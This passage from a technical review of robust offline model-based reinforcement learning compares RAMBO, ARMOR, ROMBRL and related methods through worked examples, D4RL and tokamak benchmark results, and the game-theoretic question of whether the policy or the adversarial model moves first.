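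In the earlier example, an action leads to states worth 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a reward of 0 and γ = 0.9, the outcomes are worth 9, 4.5 and 0, and their average is 5.85. Suppose a simulated run reaches the middle state. Without subtracting the average, the update makes that state less likely because 4.5 is positive, even though the outcome is worse than average. Subtracting the average gives an advantage of −1.35, so the update correctly makes the state more likely.

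The subtraction also makes the estimate much less noisy. Suppose the network predicts a robot's next position with a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 1, and the value of each position equals the position itself. Raising the mean raises the expected value by the same amount, so the true slope is 1. An estimate of this slope from a single simulated transition has a standard deviation of about 50 without the subtraction and 1.4 with it. Without the subtraction, it would take more than a thousand times as many transitions to get an equally precise estimate.

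Both V and Q come from the critic, the network whose value estimates are also used to train the policy. An error in the critic can therefore distort the training of both the policy and the adversary.

### From a hard limit to a weighted loss

Training the model with the model gradient alone would make it arbitrarily bad. CPPO prevents this with a hard limit ξ on the model's average squared distance from the fitted model. RAMBO turns this limit into a loss term in three steps, and each step loses part of CPPO's guarantee.

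It starts by replacing the limit with a Lagrangian, which charges the model for exceeding it:

maximise over m ≥ 0: the minimum over all models M of V(π, M) + m · (average squared distance − ξ)

For a model inside the uncertainty set, the added term is zero or negative, so the result can't exceed the true worst-case value. An exact solution would still give a lower bound on the policy's real value. But because the problem isn't convex, this bound may be looser than the true worst-case value, and CPPO's theorem doesn't cover the extra gap.

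Rigter and colleagues then fix the multiplier by hand instead of optimising it. They also move the weight to the value term, so the model minimises

λ · V(π, M) + average squared distance

where λ is the adversarial weight. The limit ξ has disappeared, and with it the link between the amount of data and the size of the uncertainty set. The minimising model may now lie inside or outside the set.

In the earlier task with two steps that must both succeed, a small change in the weight λ switches the model from too optimistic to far too pessimistic. Both fitted success rates are 1, the steps have equal amounts of data, and the limit ξ on the average squared distance is 0.32. The true worst-case value is 0.18. With λ = 0.9, the loss is lowest when both rates are 0.53, which gives a value of 0.28, so the agent would overestimate the policy's worst-case value. With λ = 1.1, one rate drops to 0,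 and so does the value. The average squared distance is then 0.5, well over the limit.

Finally, RAMBO replaces the distance with the usual maximum-likelihood loss, which is simpler to calculate:

λ · V(π, M) − average of ln P(s′, r|s, a) over the recorded transitions

CPPO-LR has the same guarantee with a limit on likelihood, so this step does less damage than it seems to. It even removes the sudden jump in the two-step task if all the recorded attempts succeeded. The value stays at 1 for λ up to 0.5 and then falls smoothly as 1/(2λ). However, the CPPO-LR theorem doesn't cover networks that predict bell curves over an unbounded space, such as RAMBO's. The theory also assumes that every reward is between 0 and 1, so no value can be negative, whereas rewards predicted with a bell curve have no lower limit. If the network predicts a reward of −100 at every step and γ is 0.99, the value is −10,000.

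Outside the data, the weight λ affects how fast the model becomes pessimistic but doesn't limit how pessimistic it can become. Suppose the task had a third step that never appears in the dataset. The likelihood term would not oppose any change to that step's success rate, so any positive λ would eventually push the rate to 0. CPPO's exact worst case is just as severe there. Ni and colleagues show that several model-free methods do something similar, since their updates amount to giving every action missing from the data the lowest possible reward. RAMBO's pessimism is limited mainly by the length of training and by the network itself, because changing the network's predictions in unfamiliar states also affects its predictions for the data.

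### The training loop

Rigter and colleagues put these parts together as follows:

1. Fit seven networks to the data by maximum likelihood, and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Simulate short runs of two or five steps from recorded states, picking one of the five networks at random for each run.
3. Update the policy and the critic 1,000 times, using equal amounts of recorded and simulated data.
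4. Update the networks 1,000 times with the combined loss. Each update uses 256 recorded transitions for the likelihood and 256 simulated ones for the model gradient.
5. Return to step 2, for 2,000 rounds in total.

A full run takes 24 to 30 hours on half of a graphics card. DRPG searches until its model is within a chosen tolerance of the worst case, while RAMBO makes a fixed number of updates. RAMBO's search error, the η in the CPPO guarantee, is therefore unknown, and nothing in the algorithm makes it shrink.

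RAMBO behaved as intended in two small tests. In one, the data contained only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and larger actions led to better states. An ordinary model-based method chose an action near 1, where its model predicted high rewards but had no data to support them. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, RAMBO chose about 0.3, the best action in the data.

The other test compared RAMBO with COMBO, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions from the start. The data covered several separate ranges of actions. COMBO's low values between the ranges could trap the policy at a mediocre action, because the policy would have to pass through them to improve gradually. RAMBO becomes pessimistic slowly, so the policy can move to a better range first. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41, where the best action in the data was worth 1.5. However, RAMBO still overrates unfamiliar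 actions early in training, so stopping too soon is risky.

### The 2022 results

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets roughly 0 and an expert gets roughly 100. Twelve of the datasets come from three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, a cheetah, a hopper and a walker. Each robot has one dataset from a random policy, two from partly trained policies, and one that combines data from a partly trained policy and an expert.

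RAMBO's total score on these datasets was 826.2, the highest in the comparison, ahead of MOReL at 773.0 and COMBO at 769.7. Without adversarial updates, RAMBO's total fell to 694.4. Part of the difference comes from how Rigter and colleagues chose the settings, so it is weaker evidence for training the model as an opponent than it looks. They tried three combinations of run length and adversarial weight (λ) on each dataset, measured the policies in the simulator, and reported the best score. One combination had λ = 0, and it gave the best score on four of the twelve datasets.

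Their results for each combination allow a fairer comparison. The table uses only five-step runs and the same weight for every dataset. Each number is a total over four datasets.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 273.1 | 278.4 |
| Hopper | 176.9 | 290.9 |
| Walker | 234.2 | 170.8 |
| Total | 684.2 | 740.1 |

The gain is now 56 points instead of 132. Adversarial training helped the hopper a lot, made almost no difference to the cheetah, and appears to have hurt the walker, although the walker's scores varied widely between runs. The value estimates for the walker sometimes grew enormously even with λ = 0, so the adversary isn't the only source of instability.

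An offline agent can't test its policies before choosing a setting. Rigter and colleagues therefore also tried a rule that picks the setting with low, stable value estimates. With this rule, the total was 785.5, still slightly above MOReL's.

RAMBO did much worse on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. It scored 67.0 out of a possible 600 over six datasets, while IQL, which doesn't use a model, scored 378.0. MOPO and MOReL scored 0, so the problem wasn't specific to RAMBO. In his thesis, Rigter suggests that adversarial training may be too slow for this task. Its states and actions have more than 50 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the other robots, so the adversary has to make the model pessimistic in many more unfamiliar situations. He also notes that a single bell curve can't represent several distinct outcomes,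 which would limit RAMBO in many real tasks.

### The objection to RAMBO's weight

The published weight, λ = 0.0003, is tiny, and Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried larger ones in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. On the cheetah dataset that mixes medium and expert runs, weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave nearly the same value estimates. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimates diverged to very negative numbers. Across nine datasets, the gradient of the adversarial term exploded in two cases at 0.05 and in seven at 0.1. They conclude that λ has almost no effect when it is small and ruins training when it is larger, so the designer has no reliable way to choose the degree of pessimism.

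Qiao and colleagues give two causes. The first is the fixed multiplier. In the Lagrangian, the multiplier should rise when the model strays too far from the data and fall when it stays too close, but a constant weight can't adjust. The second is the model gradient, which moves the model towards states where the value drops sharply. This can create a feedback loop in which the critic trains on the model's bad outcomes and lowers its estimates, giving the model even worse outcomes to move towards. Their method, ROMI, doesn't use the model gradient.

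Rigter and colleagues could point out that they recommended a weight far below 1 and warned that a high weight makes training unstable and the value estimates extremely negative. They could also argue that a small weight doesn't necessarily make the adversary weak, because the model receives 2 million updates and nothing in the loss opposes them outside the data. The cheetah dataset is also a poor test of whether small weights matter, since their scores on it were 92.9 without the published weight and 93.7 with it. On the hopper's medium-replay dataset, the same change raised the score from 36.7 to 93.5, far more than the variation between runs.

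That last answer is convincing for the hopper, but it conflicts with Qiao and colleagues' finding that weights up to 0.005 made almost no difference on any of their nine datasets. The implementations may explain some of the disagreement, since they used a different code library and trained for 1 million steps, half as many as the original. If λ mainly controls the adversary's speed, shorter training would weaken λ's effect.

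Their second explanation may also be incomplete. RAMBO rescales the advantages in each batch to have a standard deviation of 1, so a steep drop in value can't make them large on average. If their runs also rescaled advantages, the explosion must have come from the other factor in the model gradient, the slope of ln P. For a bell curve, this slope is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. A network that predicts the next state to within 0.01 has slopes of around 100, so very confident networks can produce huge gradients even when differences in value are modest.

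λ is still a poor control, because a designer who wants slightly more pessimism can't know whether doubling λ will do nothing or make the value estimates collapse. Adjusting the multiplier during training would address the first cause, but the designer would then have to choose ξ, and there would still be no limit on pessimism outside the data.

### Comparing the policy with a reference

ARMOR changes what the adversary tries to minimise. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the user already has a reference policy, such as the rules that currently control a machine. The agent then solves

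maximise over policies π: the minimum, over models M in U, of V(π, M) − V(π_ref, M)

ARMOR uses relative pessimism, meaning that its adversary looks for the model in which the new policy does worst compared with a reference policy. The idea comes from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used an adversarial critic instead of a model and compared the new policy with the one that had collected the data. ARMOR's reference can be any policy, even one that takes actions missing from the data.

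If the agent copies the reference, the difference is 0 in every model. The best policy's worst-case difference is therefore at least 0. The real environment is one of the models in U, so this policy can't do worse there than the reference.

This argument holds only if the real environment is in U, the agent can choose the reference policy, and the game is solved exactly. U doesn't have to be small. When U is far too large, every policy can look equally bad under CPPO, whereas under ARMOR the agent falls back on the reference.

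Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of five cells. The agent starts in the middle. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, but the data only contain moves to the left. The reference policy always goes right. If the models in U allow any reward from 0 to 1 at the right end and there is no discounting, CPPO goes left, because 0.1 is certain and the worst case on the right is 0. ARMOR goes right, because it compares its policy with the reference. Going left could give a return 0.9 lower than the reference's, while going right always gives the same return.

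The same example shows the drawback of relative pessimism. If the right end actually gives a reward of 0, ARMOR's policy still goes there and gets nothing, while CPPO's gets 0.1. ARMOR's guarantee of doing no worse than the reference holds, but its policy gives up a reward that the data supported. Choosing the reference therefore means deciding what the agent should guard against. Doing no worse than the reference is probably the right goal for a hospital that wants to improve on a treatment rule it already trusts, but it makes less sense when the reference is arbitrary.

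### How much ARMOR can improve

ARMOR also has a guarantee like CPPO's. If the size of U grows in the right proportion to ln(K/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss compared with any policy π\* is at most

c · (√C(π\*) + √C(π_ref)) · V_max/(1 − γ) · √( ln(K/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible value and C is the coverage coefficient of each policy. The data now have to cover the reference as well. If C is 9 for π\* and 1 for the reference, the factor in brackets is 4. If C is 100 for the reference, the factor is 13. When the reference is the policy that collected the data, its coefficient is 1 and the bound is almost the same as CPPO's. In the corridor, the data say nothing about the reference's path, so C(π_ref) is infinite and this guarantee is empty.

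If the reference is the best policy for one of the models in U, no policy can beat it in that model, so the worst-case difference can't be above 0 and improvement isn't guaranteed. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this applies to CPPO's policy, to ARMOR's own policy and even to the best policy for the most optimistic model. Running ARMOR repeatedly on its own output therefore guarantees no further improvement. ARMOR also can't be relied on to repair a policy that has exploited the fitted model's errors, because that policy is optimal for a model in U.

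### ARMOR's algorithm

ARMOR uses one model network, two critics and a policy. The adversary consists of the model and the critics, which together minimise

f(s, π) − f(s, π_ref) + β · (Bellman error + κ · misfit to the data)

Here f(s, π) is a critic's estimate of the value of the policy's action in state s. The misfit is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions plus a penalty for wrong rewards. The weights β and κ replace the hard constraints, as λ does in RAMBO. The Bellman error measures how far a critic's estimate of an action's value is from the value the model implies.

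Training the model to reduce the Bellman error makes it adversarial without RAMBO's model gradient. Suppose a critic has lowered its estimate for the new policy's action to 4, while the model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the model implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the squared error is 2.25. Training can reduce this error by raising the critic's estimate or by making the model predict a worse next state. A next state worth 3.33 would reduce the error to zero. The misfit term penalizes such a prediction if the data contradict it, but the model can change freely if there are no data nearby.

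The relative objective should also remove one cause of runaway pessimism. Lowering the model's reward by the same amount everywhere helps RAMBO's adversary but not ARMOR's, because the new policy and the reference lose equally. ARMOR's adversary benefits only from changes that reduce the new policy's return more than the reference's. The model can still become too pessimistic in regions that the reference never visits.

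The policy's learning rate is a thousandth of the adversary's, so the model and critics can adjust to the policy before it changes much, as a follower adjusts to a leader. ARMOR simulates both policies for whole episodes from recorded states, while RAMBO simulates at most five steps. A run takes six to seven hours on one graphics card.

### ARMOR's experiments

When no reference policy is available, ARMOR trains one to copy the actions in the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this version on nine of the twelve MuJoCo datasets, leaving out the random ones. Its scores total 788.6, compared with 753.1 for RAMBO. RAMBO scored higher on the cheetah's medium dataset (77.6 against 54.2), while ARMOR scored higher on the walker's medium-expert dataset (112.2 against 68.3). The earlier method with an adversarial critic and no model totaled 792.4, so the model brought no overall advantage on these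 tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran ARMOR with a model trained just to fit the data, while keeping the critics adversarial. The total score fell by only 26 points, to 762.3, and most of the drop came from two datasets with varied data. Adversarial critics therefore seem to provide most of the pessimism, and the adversarial model adds a smaller benefit. However, ARMOR without the adversarial model has no theoretical guarantee and could do badly on other tasks.

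Another experiment tested the claim that ARMOR does no worse than its reference policy. The reference policy was trained to imitate expert data, while ARMOR received worse data. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted ARMOR as no worse whenever its confidence interval overlapped the reference's. By this test, ARMOR was no worse on all 14 datasets, and it was clearly better on five. The test is lenient, especially when results are noisy, because noise makes an overlap more likely.

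It also helped that ARMOR's policy began as the reference plus a small learned correction and changed slowly. When Bhardwaj and colleagues instead started from a policy trained to imitate the reference on the worse data, some results were far below the reference. An exact solution of the game wouldn't depend on the initial policy, so part of the measured safety comes from that policy rather than the adversary.

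ARMOR can perform worse when its reference policy is poor. On the hopper's medium dataset, it scored 101.4 with a reference that imitated the recorded behaviour. With a reference that imitated random behaviour, its best score across weights β from 0.01 to 1,000 was 40.8, still far above the reference's own score of 1.2. The gap between 101.4 and 40.8 is consistent with the role of C(π_ref) in the bound, although the different starting policies may explain part of it.

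### Where ARMOR's guarantee stops

Under the theorem, ARMOR is safe for any uncertainty set large enough to contain the real environment. The experiments vary β, which scales the Bellman error and the misfit together, rather than the size of that set, so a result that holds for many values of β doesn't directly test the theorem. The other settings have no such guarantee, and the user still has to tune them.

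As with CPPO, the search error η weakens the guarantee, so a policy that appears to match the reference may be up to η worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak. A user who needs the guarantee should therefore test the new policy against the reference before relying on it.

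## Does it matter whether the policy or the model moves first?

In the max-min objective, the policy moves first and the worst-case model replies. In the opposite order, the model comes first and the policy adapts to it:

minimise over models M in U: the maximum, over policies π, of V(π, M)

This min-max value can't be lower than the max-min value, because the policy replies to a known model. An offline agent must choose its policy before it learns what the real environment is like, so only the max-min value is a guarantee. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) make this argument about robots that train in a simulator and then work in uncertain conditions. They criticise earlier adversarial methods for treating the two moves as simultaneous.

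### When the order makes no difference

For convex state-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément proves that the two values are equal as long as the policy can choose actions at random. In the lamp example, "up" works with probability p and "down" with probability 1 − p. If the policy moves first, choosing each action with probability 0.5 succeeds half the time, whatever p is. If the model moves first, the most harmful choice is p = 0.5, and every policy then succeeds half the time.

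The proof applies the standard minimax theorem one step at a time, because the value as a whole isn't concave in the policy or convex in the model, as the theorem requires. With the next states' values held fixed, the result of a single step is linear in the action probabilities and in the transition probabilities, so the theorem holds in each state. Rectangularity then lets the proof combine the states. For state-action rectangular sets, the result needs neither convexity nor randomisation, because the opponent picks the worst outcome for every action separately and so gains nothing from seeing the policy first.

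The order can still matter in practice when the two values are equal. At p = 0.5, always choosing "up" is as good as any other policy, but its worst-case success rate is 0. An agent that finds the worst model first and then trains a policy in it could therefore end up with no protection. The agent needs a pair in which the policy is best for the model and the model is worst for the policy. Grand-Clément shows that such a pair exists exactly when the two values are equal.

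### When the order changes the answer

The two orders can give different values when the set of models links the transition probabilities of different states. Suppose a robot must leave a building by the east or the west exit. Each exit has two doors, and the robot gets out if at least one of them opens. Each east door opens with probability t and each west door with probability 1 − t, where t is unknown. If the policy moves first, the best policy is to choose an exit by coin toss. The opponent can then set t to 0 or 1, and the robot gets out half of the time. If the model moves first, the most harmful choice is t = 0.5, and either exit works with probability 0.75. An agent that solved the min-max problem would therefore report 0.75, although no policy can guarantee more than 0.5.

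Neural networks can create a gap even for rectangular sets. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, the model chooses which side of it is icy, and the policy network outputs a bell curve over steering angles. Tossing a coin between left and right would succeed half the time, but a single bell curve can't have two peaks. A wide curve might go left 30% of the time, right 30% of the time and hit the obstacle otherwise, which guarantees only a 30% chance of success. If the model moves first, its best option is to ice each side with probability 0.5, and a policy that picks either side then succeeds half the time.

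Huang and colleagues explain that the two orders usually give different answers because the value is neither concave in the policy network's weights nor convex in the adversary's. They add that we can't expect to find the global solution of such a game efficiently, which is consistent with the NP-hardness results for general uncertainty sets.

### Why simultaneous updates go round in circles

Even when the two values are equal, simple gradient updates may not find the solution. Let x be the policy's probability of "up" minus 0.5, and let y be p minus 0.5. The lamp's success rate is then 0.5 + 2xy, so the game reduces to f(x, y) = xy. The policy raises f by changing x, the model lowers it by changing y, and the solution is x = y = 0.

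If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the updates are

new x = x + ηy, new y = y − ηx

Squaring and adding gives (new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step takes the pair further from the solution. With η = 0.1, a pair that starts at (1, 0) circles the solution about every 63 steps and doubles its distance from it in about 140 steps. With a smaller step size, the pair still spirals away, but more slowly.

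If the players take turns instead, x² + ηxy + y² stays constant and they cycle forever. RAMBO alternates its updates in a similar way, although its likelihood term should damp the cycles where there is data. The average of the points the players visit is close to the solution. This fits with Guha's guarantee, which covers the average over all rounds, not the last policy.

The circling stops if the algorithm finds the worst-case model for the current policy before every policy step, as DRPG's double loop does. Doing so brought the lamp policy to within one step of the solution.

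Cycles also occur in exact algorithms for small rectangular problems. Robust policy iteration is slow because it recalculates the full worst case after every policy change. An older shortcut, by Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak, holds the opponent's choice fixed while it evaluates the new policy. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that this shortcut can loop forever among suboptimal policies, and Condon reported in 1993 that many natural shortcuts fail to find the best policy. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, attribute the failures to the loss of steady improvement. Each round of policy iteration improves the policy in an ordinary decision process, but when there is an opponent, one side's improvement can undo the other's.

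Filar and Tolwinski's well-known repair takes smaller steps when a full step doesn't help. Badger and colleagues found small games in which it also loops, despite a published proof that it converges. Badger and colleagues' algorithm adds a correction step to the fast method and always converges. In their tests, it was several orders of magnitude faster than other methods that are guaranteed to converge.

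### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first, anticipating the follower's best reply. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) applies this idea to online learning. The policy player maximises reward in the learned model, and the model player minimises prediction error on the data that the policy collects. The model isn't an adversary, but the two players still interfere with each other, because a new policy visits situations where the old model may be wrong.

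Either the policy or the model can lead. When the policy leads, the agent fits the model closely to the newest data and then changes the policy slightly. When the model leads, the agent optimises the policy fully and then changes the model slightly, in practice by training it on all the data collected so far. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared both approaches with simultaneous updates on four simulated robot tasks, including turning a pen with a 24-joint hand, with five runs each. Both leader-based versions learned quickly and steadily. Simultaneous updates with small steps nearly always solved the tasks eventually but took far longer, and those with large steps made no consistent progress.

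Whether it was better for the policy or the model to lead depended on what changed. When the experimenters changed the length of a robot arm's forearm during training, the policy-led version recovered faster because it soon discarded the outdated data. When they moved the arm's targets, the model-led version recovered faster because its model was accurate in more places.

When the policy leads and the model follows, the model has many best replies in the offline setting, because many different models fit the data equally well. The usual convention in a Stackelberg game is to assume the follower picks the best reply that is worst for the leader. This convention turns the game of Rajeswaran and colleagues into the max-min problem over well-fitting models.

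Huang and colleagues also make the policy the leader, but they change the adversary's objective because an adversary that only lowers the agent's return may create environments that no policy can solve. Their adversary is also rewarded for the return that a second, freshly trained agent can achieve in the same environment. When the two objectives are weighted equally, the adversary maximises the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own.

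### The leader's gradient

ROMBRL, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, brings the Stackelberg approach to offline learning with a model. The policy, with weights θ, leads. The model, with weights φ, follows by minimising

L = V + m · (misfit − ε)

where V is the policy's value in the model. The misfit is the average KL divergence between the fitted model's predictions and the current model's on the recorded states and actions. The limit ε sets the size of the uncertainty set, and m is the multiplier that enforces it.

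An ordinary policy gradient treats the model as fixed. The leader's gradient also counts the effect of the policy on the model's reply. At the best reply, the slope of L with respect to φ is 0, and it must stay 0 when θ changes slightly. This gives

∂²L/∂φ∂θ + ∂²L/∂φ² · dφ/dθ = 0

Solving for dφ/dθ and applying the chain rule to V gives the total gradient:

dV/dθ = ∂V/∂θ − (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)ᵀ (∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∂V/∂φ

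The second term is the correction, which multiplies the model's effect on the value by how much the model's response shifts when the policy changes.

A small example shows that the correction isn't always an improvement. Suppose a robot runs at speed x, the floor's grip differs from the fitted model's by y, and the value is x + xy − x²/4. The misfit is y² and ε is 0.25, so the data allow y between −0.5 and 0.5. At any positive speed, the worst case is y = −0.5, so the best speed is 1, with a worst-case value of 0.25.

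With the multiplier m fixed at 1, the model's best reply is y = −x/2. Without the correction, the updates settle at x = 1, the right answer. With it, they settle at x = 0.67, where the worst-case value is only 0.22. The correction slows the robot down because the fixed multiplier makes the floor seem to get more slippery as the robot speeds up, whereas in the actual uncertainty set the worst floor is the same at every speed. But the uncorrected updates reach the right answer because m happens to be 1. With m = 2 and no correction, the robot runs at x = 1.33, and the worst-case value is again 0.22.

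### Updating the multiplier

ROMBRL therefore adjusts the multiplier m during training. It raises m while the misfit is above ε and lowers m while the misfit is below ε, but never lets m fall below 0. This restores the explicit limit that RAMBO's fixed weight removed.

The correction must now also include the change in the multiplier. Chen and colleagues derive it from the conditions for a constrained minimum. They don't mention that their formula makes the correction exactly 0 when the model has reached its worst case at the edge of the set. The model already lowers the value as much as the set allows, so a tiny shift along the edge has no first-order effect on it.

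The correction matters only while the model hasn't reached its worst case, and it doesn't change which policy is best. In the example, suppose the speed is 1, m is 1 and the model has only reached y = −0.4. The ordinary gradient is 0.1, so the robot would speed up. The correction subtracts 0.11 and leaves about −0.01, close to the true slope of 0. Near the solution, the correction has nearly the same effect as letting the model take one Newton step (a step that uses curvature as well as slope) towards its worst case before the policy moves.

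The method also needs the model to learn fastest, the multiplier more slowly and the policy slowest, so that each can be updated as if the faster ones had already converged.

Even then, convergence is only local. Chen and colleagues rely on a theorem by Fiez and colleagues, under which the updates converge if they start close enough to a local equilibrium, use unbiased gradient estimates and shrink their step sizes at a suitable rate. The theorem doesn't ensure that a neural network starts close enough. At a local equilibrium, no nearby policy is better against the model's local responses, but a much more harmful model may exist elsewhere in the set. The policy's value at the equilibrium therefore isn't necessarily a lower bound on its real value.

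### Cutting the cost of second derivatives

Computing the correction requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per model weight. For a model with a million weights, the matrix has a trillion entries. Huang and colleagues' method has the same problem, and just computing the matrix takes time proportional to the square of the number of weights.

Chen and colleagues avoid building the matrix by replacing the second derivatives of ln P with products of first derivatives. If g is the gradient of ln P, the average of g gᵀ is the Fisher information matrix, which equals minus the average of the second derivatives of ln P. The estimated matrix is then a diagonal matrix plus a few of these products, one for each sampled transition or run.

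The Woodbury identity makes a matrix of this kind cheap to invert. With a single product, it says that

(cI + uuᵀ)⁻¹ b = b/c − u · (uᵀb) / (c(c + uᵀu))

The right side needs only two inner products and some scaling, so the number of operations is proportional to the length of u. With M sampled transitions and N model weights, the agent inverts M-by-M matrices instead of an N-by-N one, and the total number of operations is proportional to M²N. Without the identity, it would be proportional to MN² plus a term between N² and N^2.373. With M = 100 and N = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants, the identity reduces the total from more than 10¹⁴ operations to about 10¹⁰.

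The Fisher approximation is less accurate than Chen and colleagues suggest. The identity behind it holds when every outcome has equal weight, but here the later return weights each outcome. They argue that the later rewards cause no error, but their argument treats those rewards as independent of the next state, when in fact they depend on it. For example, if the value of a robot's next position is the square of that position, the approximation omits a term of 2 from the second derivative with respect to the predicted mean. For the recorded data, the approximation is exact only if the current model equals the fitted one.

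ROMBRL's simulated runs also go out of date as the model changes. ROMBRL reuses each batch for several updates, but ignores transitions whose probabilities have already moved too far in the direction of the update.

### ROMBRL's results with and without noise

Chen and colleagues trained ROMBRL on the 12 MuJoCo datasets from D4RL and then tested the policies with noise that was absent from training. At every test step, they added Gaussian noise to the change in each state variable, with a standard deviation of 5% of that change. They ran each method with three random seeds according to the results tables, or five according to an appendix, and averaged the scores over the last 100 training epochs. They set the limit ε to 10 for every dataset.

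The table shows mean scores on the nine datasets that aren't from random policies. CQL, EDAC and RORL don't use a model, and MOBILE uses a penalty based on model uncertainty.

| Algorithm | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

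ROMBRL scored about three points lower than MOBILE without noise and eight points higher with noise. Across all 12 datasets with noise, ROMBRL averaged 77.7 to MOBILE's 70.7 and ranked first on seven.

The drops for the other methods are hard to interpret. Their scores without noise come from a public code repository and their scores with noise come from new training runs, so a drop can reflect a bad run as well as the noise. EDAC's standard deviation was about 40 points on three datasets, which suggests that some runs failed completely. RAMBO scored 13.7 and 19.5 on two walker datasets but averaged 80.1 on the other seven, with no score below 65.

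Another test suggests that noise wasn't the main cause. Chen and colleagues doubled the noise to 10% on the four hopper datasets and retested the strongest competitor on each. Its score fell by two to five points on three datasets and rose by almost five on the fourth. Since doubling the noise had so little effect, 5% noise is unlikely to explain losses of 20 points, although these competitors may be less sensitive to noise than the rest. Testing the same trained policies with and without noise would show how much of the loss it caused.

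The other benchmark was a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields to produce nuclear fusion. The simulator was a set of neural networks trained on records from a real device in San Diego, and the offline dataset had 111,305 transitions. The policy controlled five actuators to make the plasma's pressure, density or rotation follow a target. ROMBRL's mean tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL, 155.5 for MOBILE and 167.6 for RAMBO. It came first on density and rotation, and second on pressure, behind EDAC.

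None of the methods were tuned for the tokamak. They all reused their settings from the walker's medium-expert dataset, where RAMBO had scored 19.5 and ROMBRL 110.7. RAMBO's errors on rotation also varied widely between runs, with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 260. The result is better evidence that ROMBRL works without tuning than that RAMBO's approach fails on this task.

### Which part of ROMBRL helps

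Chen and colleagues compared three update rules on the walker's medium dataset. Plain alternating updates did worst, the correction with a fixed multiplier did slightly better, and the full method did much better. They conclude that the policy has to anticipate changes at the boundary of the uncertainty set.

But the full method also updates the multiplier, so it differs from the others in two ways. The comparison doesn't include a version with plain alternating updates and an adjustable multiplier. That version would be simpler and need less compute, and it might do just as well, because the constrained correction vanishes once the model has reached the worst case for the current policy.

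They also varied the learning rates on the hopper's medium-replay dataset. The score collapsed to about 3.3 when the policy learned at least as fast as the model, for example when both rates were 0.01. It was high when the model's rate was 0.01 and the policy's was 0.0001. This agrees with the theory, although a rate of 0.01 is high enough to destabilise many policy networks even without an adversary.

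### What random noise can show

ROMBRL trains a policy for the worst model in a set, but the noise in these tests is random. It pushes the robot in different directions from step to step, so most of it cancels out. Over 100 similar steps, independent errors of 5% typically add up to half of one step's movement, while 5% errors that are always in the same direction add up to five steps' movement. A worst-case model's errors would also be concentrated in the moments when the robot is about to fall.

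The noise tests therefore show that ROMBRL's policies tolerate small random disturbances, which is useful on a real robot with imperfect motors. The tests are weak evidence about ROMBRL's worst-case performance, because CQL has no adversary and lost only three points, so a policy can pass them without worst-case training.

A larger ε did help against stronger noise. On the hopper's medium-replay dataset with 20% noise, policies trained with ε = 1 did worse than those trained with 20 or 50. However, ε = 10 is already large. For a single state variable with a fixed standard deviation, it lets the model's average prediction shift by about 4.5 standard deviations, far more than an accurate model should need.

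A more direct test would hold the finished policy fixed and train a new adversary to find the most harmful disturbances of a given size. An easier test would change the robot's mass or the floor's friction, as Pinto and colleagues did, which would at least produce errors that don't cancel out. Chen and colleagues report neither test.

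## Can the search be reduced to choosing among next states or a few models?

RAMBO, ARMOR and ROMBRL let the opponent adjust every weight of a neural network, which makes the opponent's search hard to control. Several other methods limit the opponent to picking the next state from a small region or a short list at each simulated step, or to picking one model for a whole run. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn these choices the way it learns actions, or a program can compare the options directly, but the true worst case may not be among them.

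### Choosing a point in a confidence interval

Robust Hallucinated Upper-Confidence RL (RH-UCRL) comes from Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a model that gives a margin of error with every prediction. Let μ(s, a) be the predicted next state and σ(s, a) the model's uncertainty about each state variable due to a lack of data. The method assumes that the model is calibrated. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average next state lies within βσ of μ for every state, action and state variable at once, where β is a known multiplier. Any plausible model then has the form

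next state = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) · z(s, a) + noise

where each component of z lies between −1 and 1, and the noise is the environment's inherent randomness.

Finding the worst-case model now means finding the worst function z. In a simulation, z works like an action, chosen by an opponent that sees the state, outputs a few numbers and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Suppose the model predicts that a braking car will be 2.0 metres from an obstacle, with σ = 0.1 and β = 2. The opponent can put the car anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2 metres away, and will usually choose 1.8.

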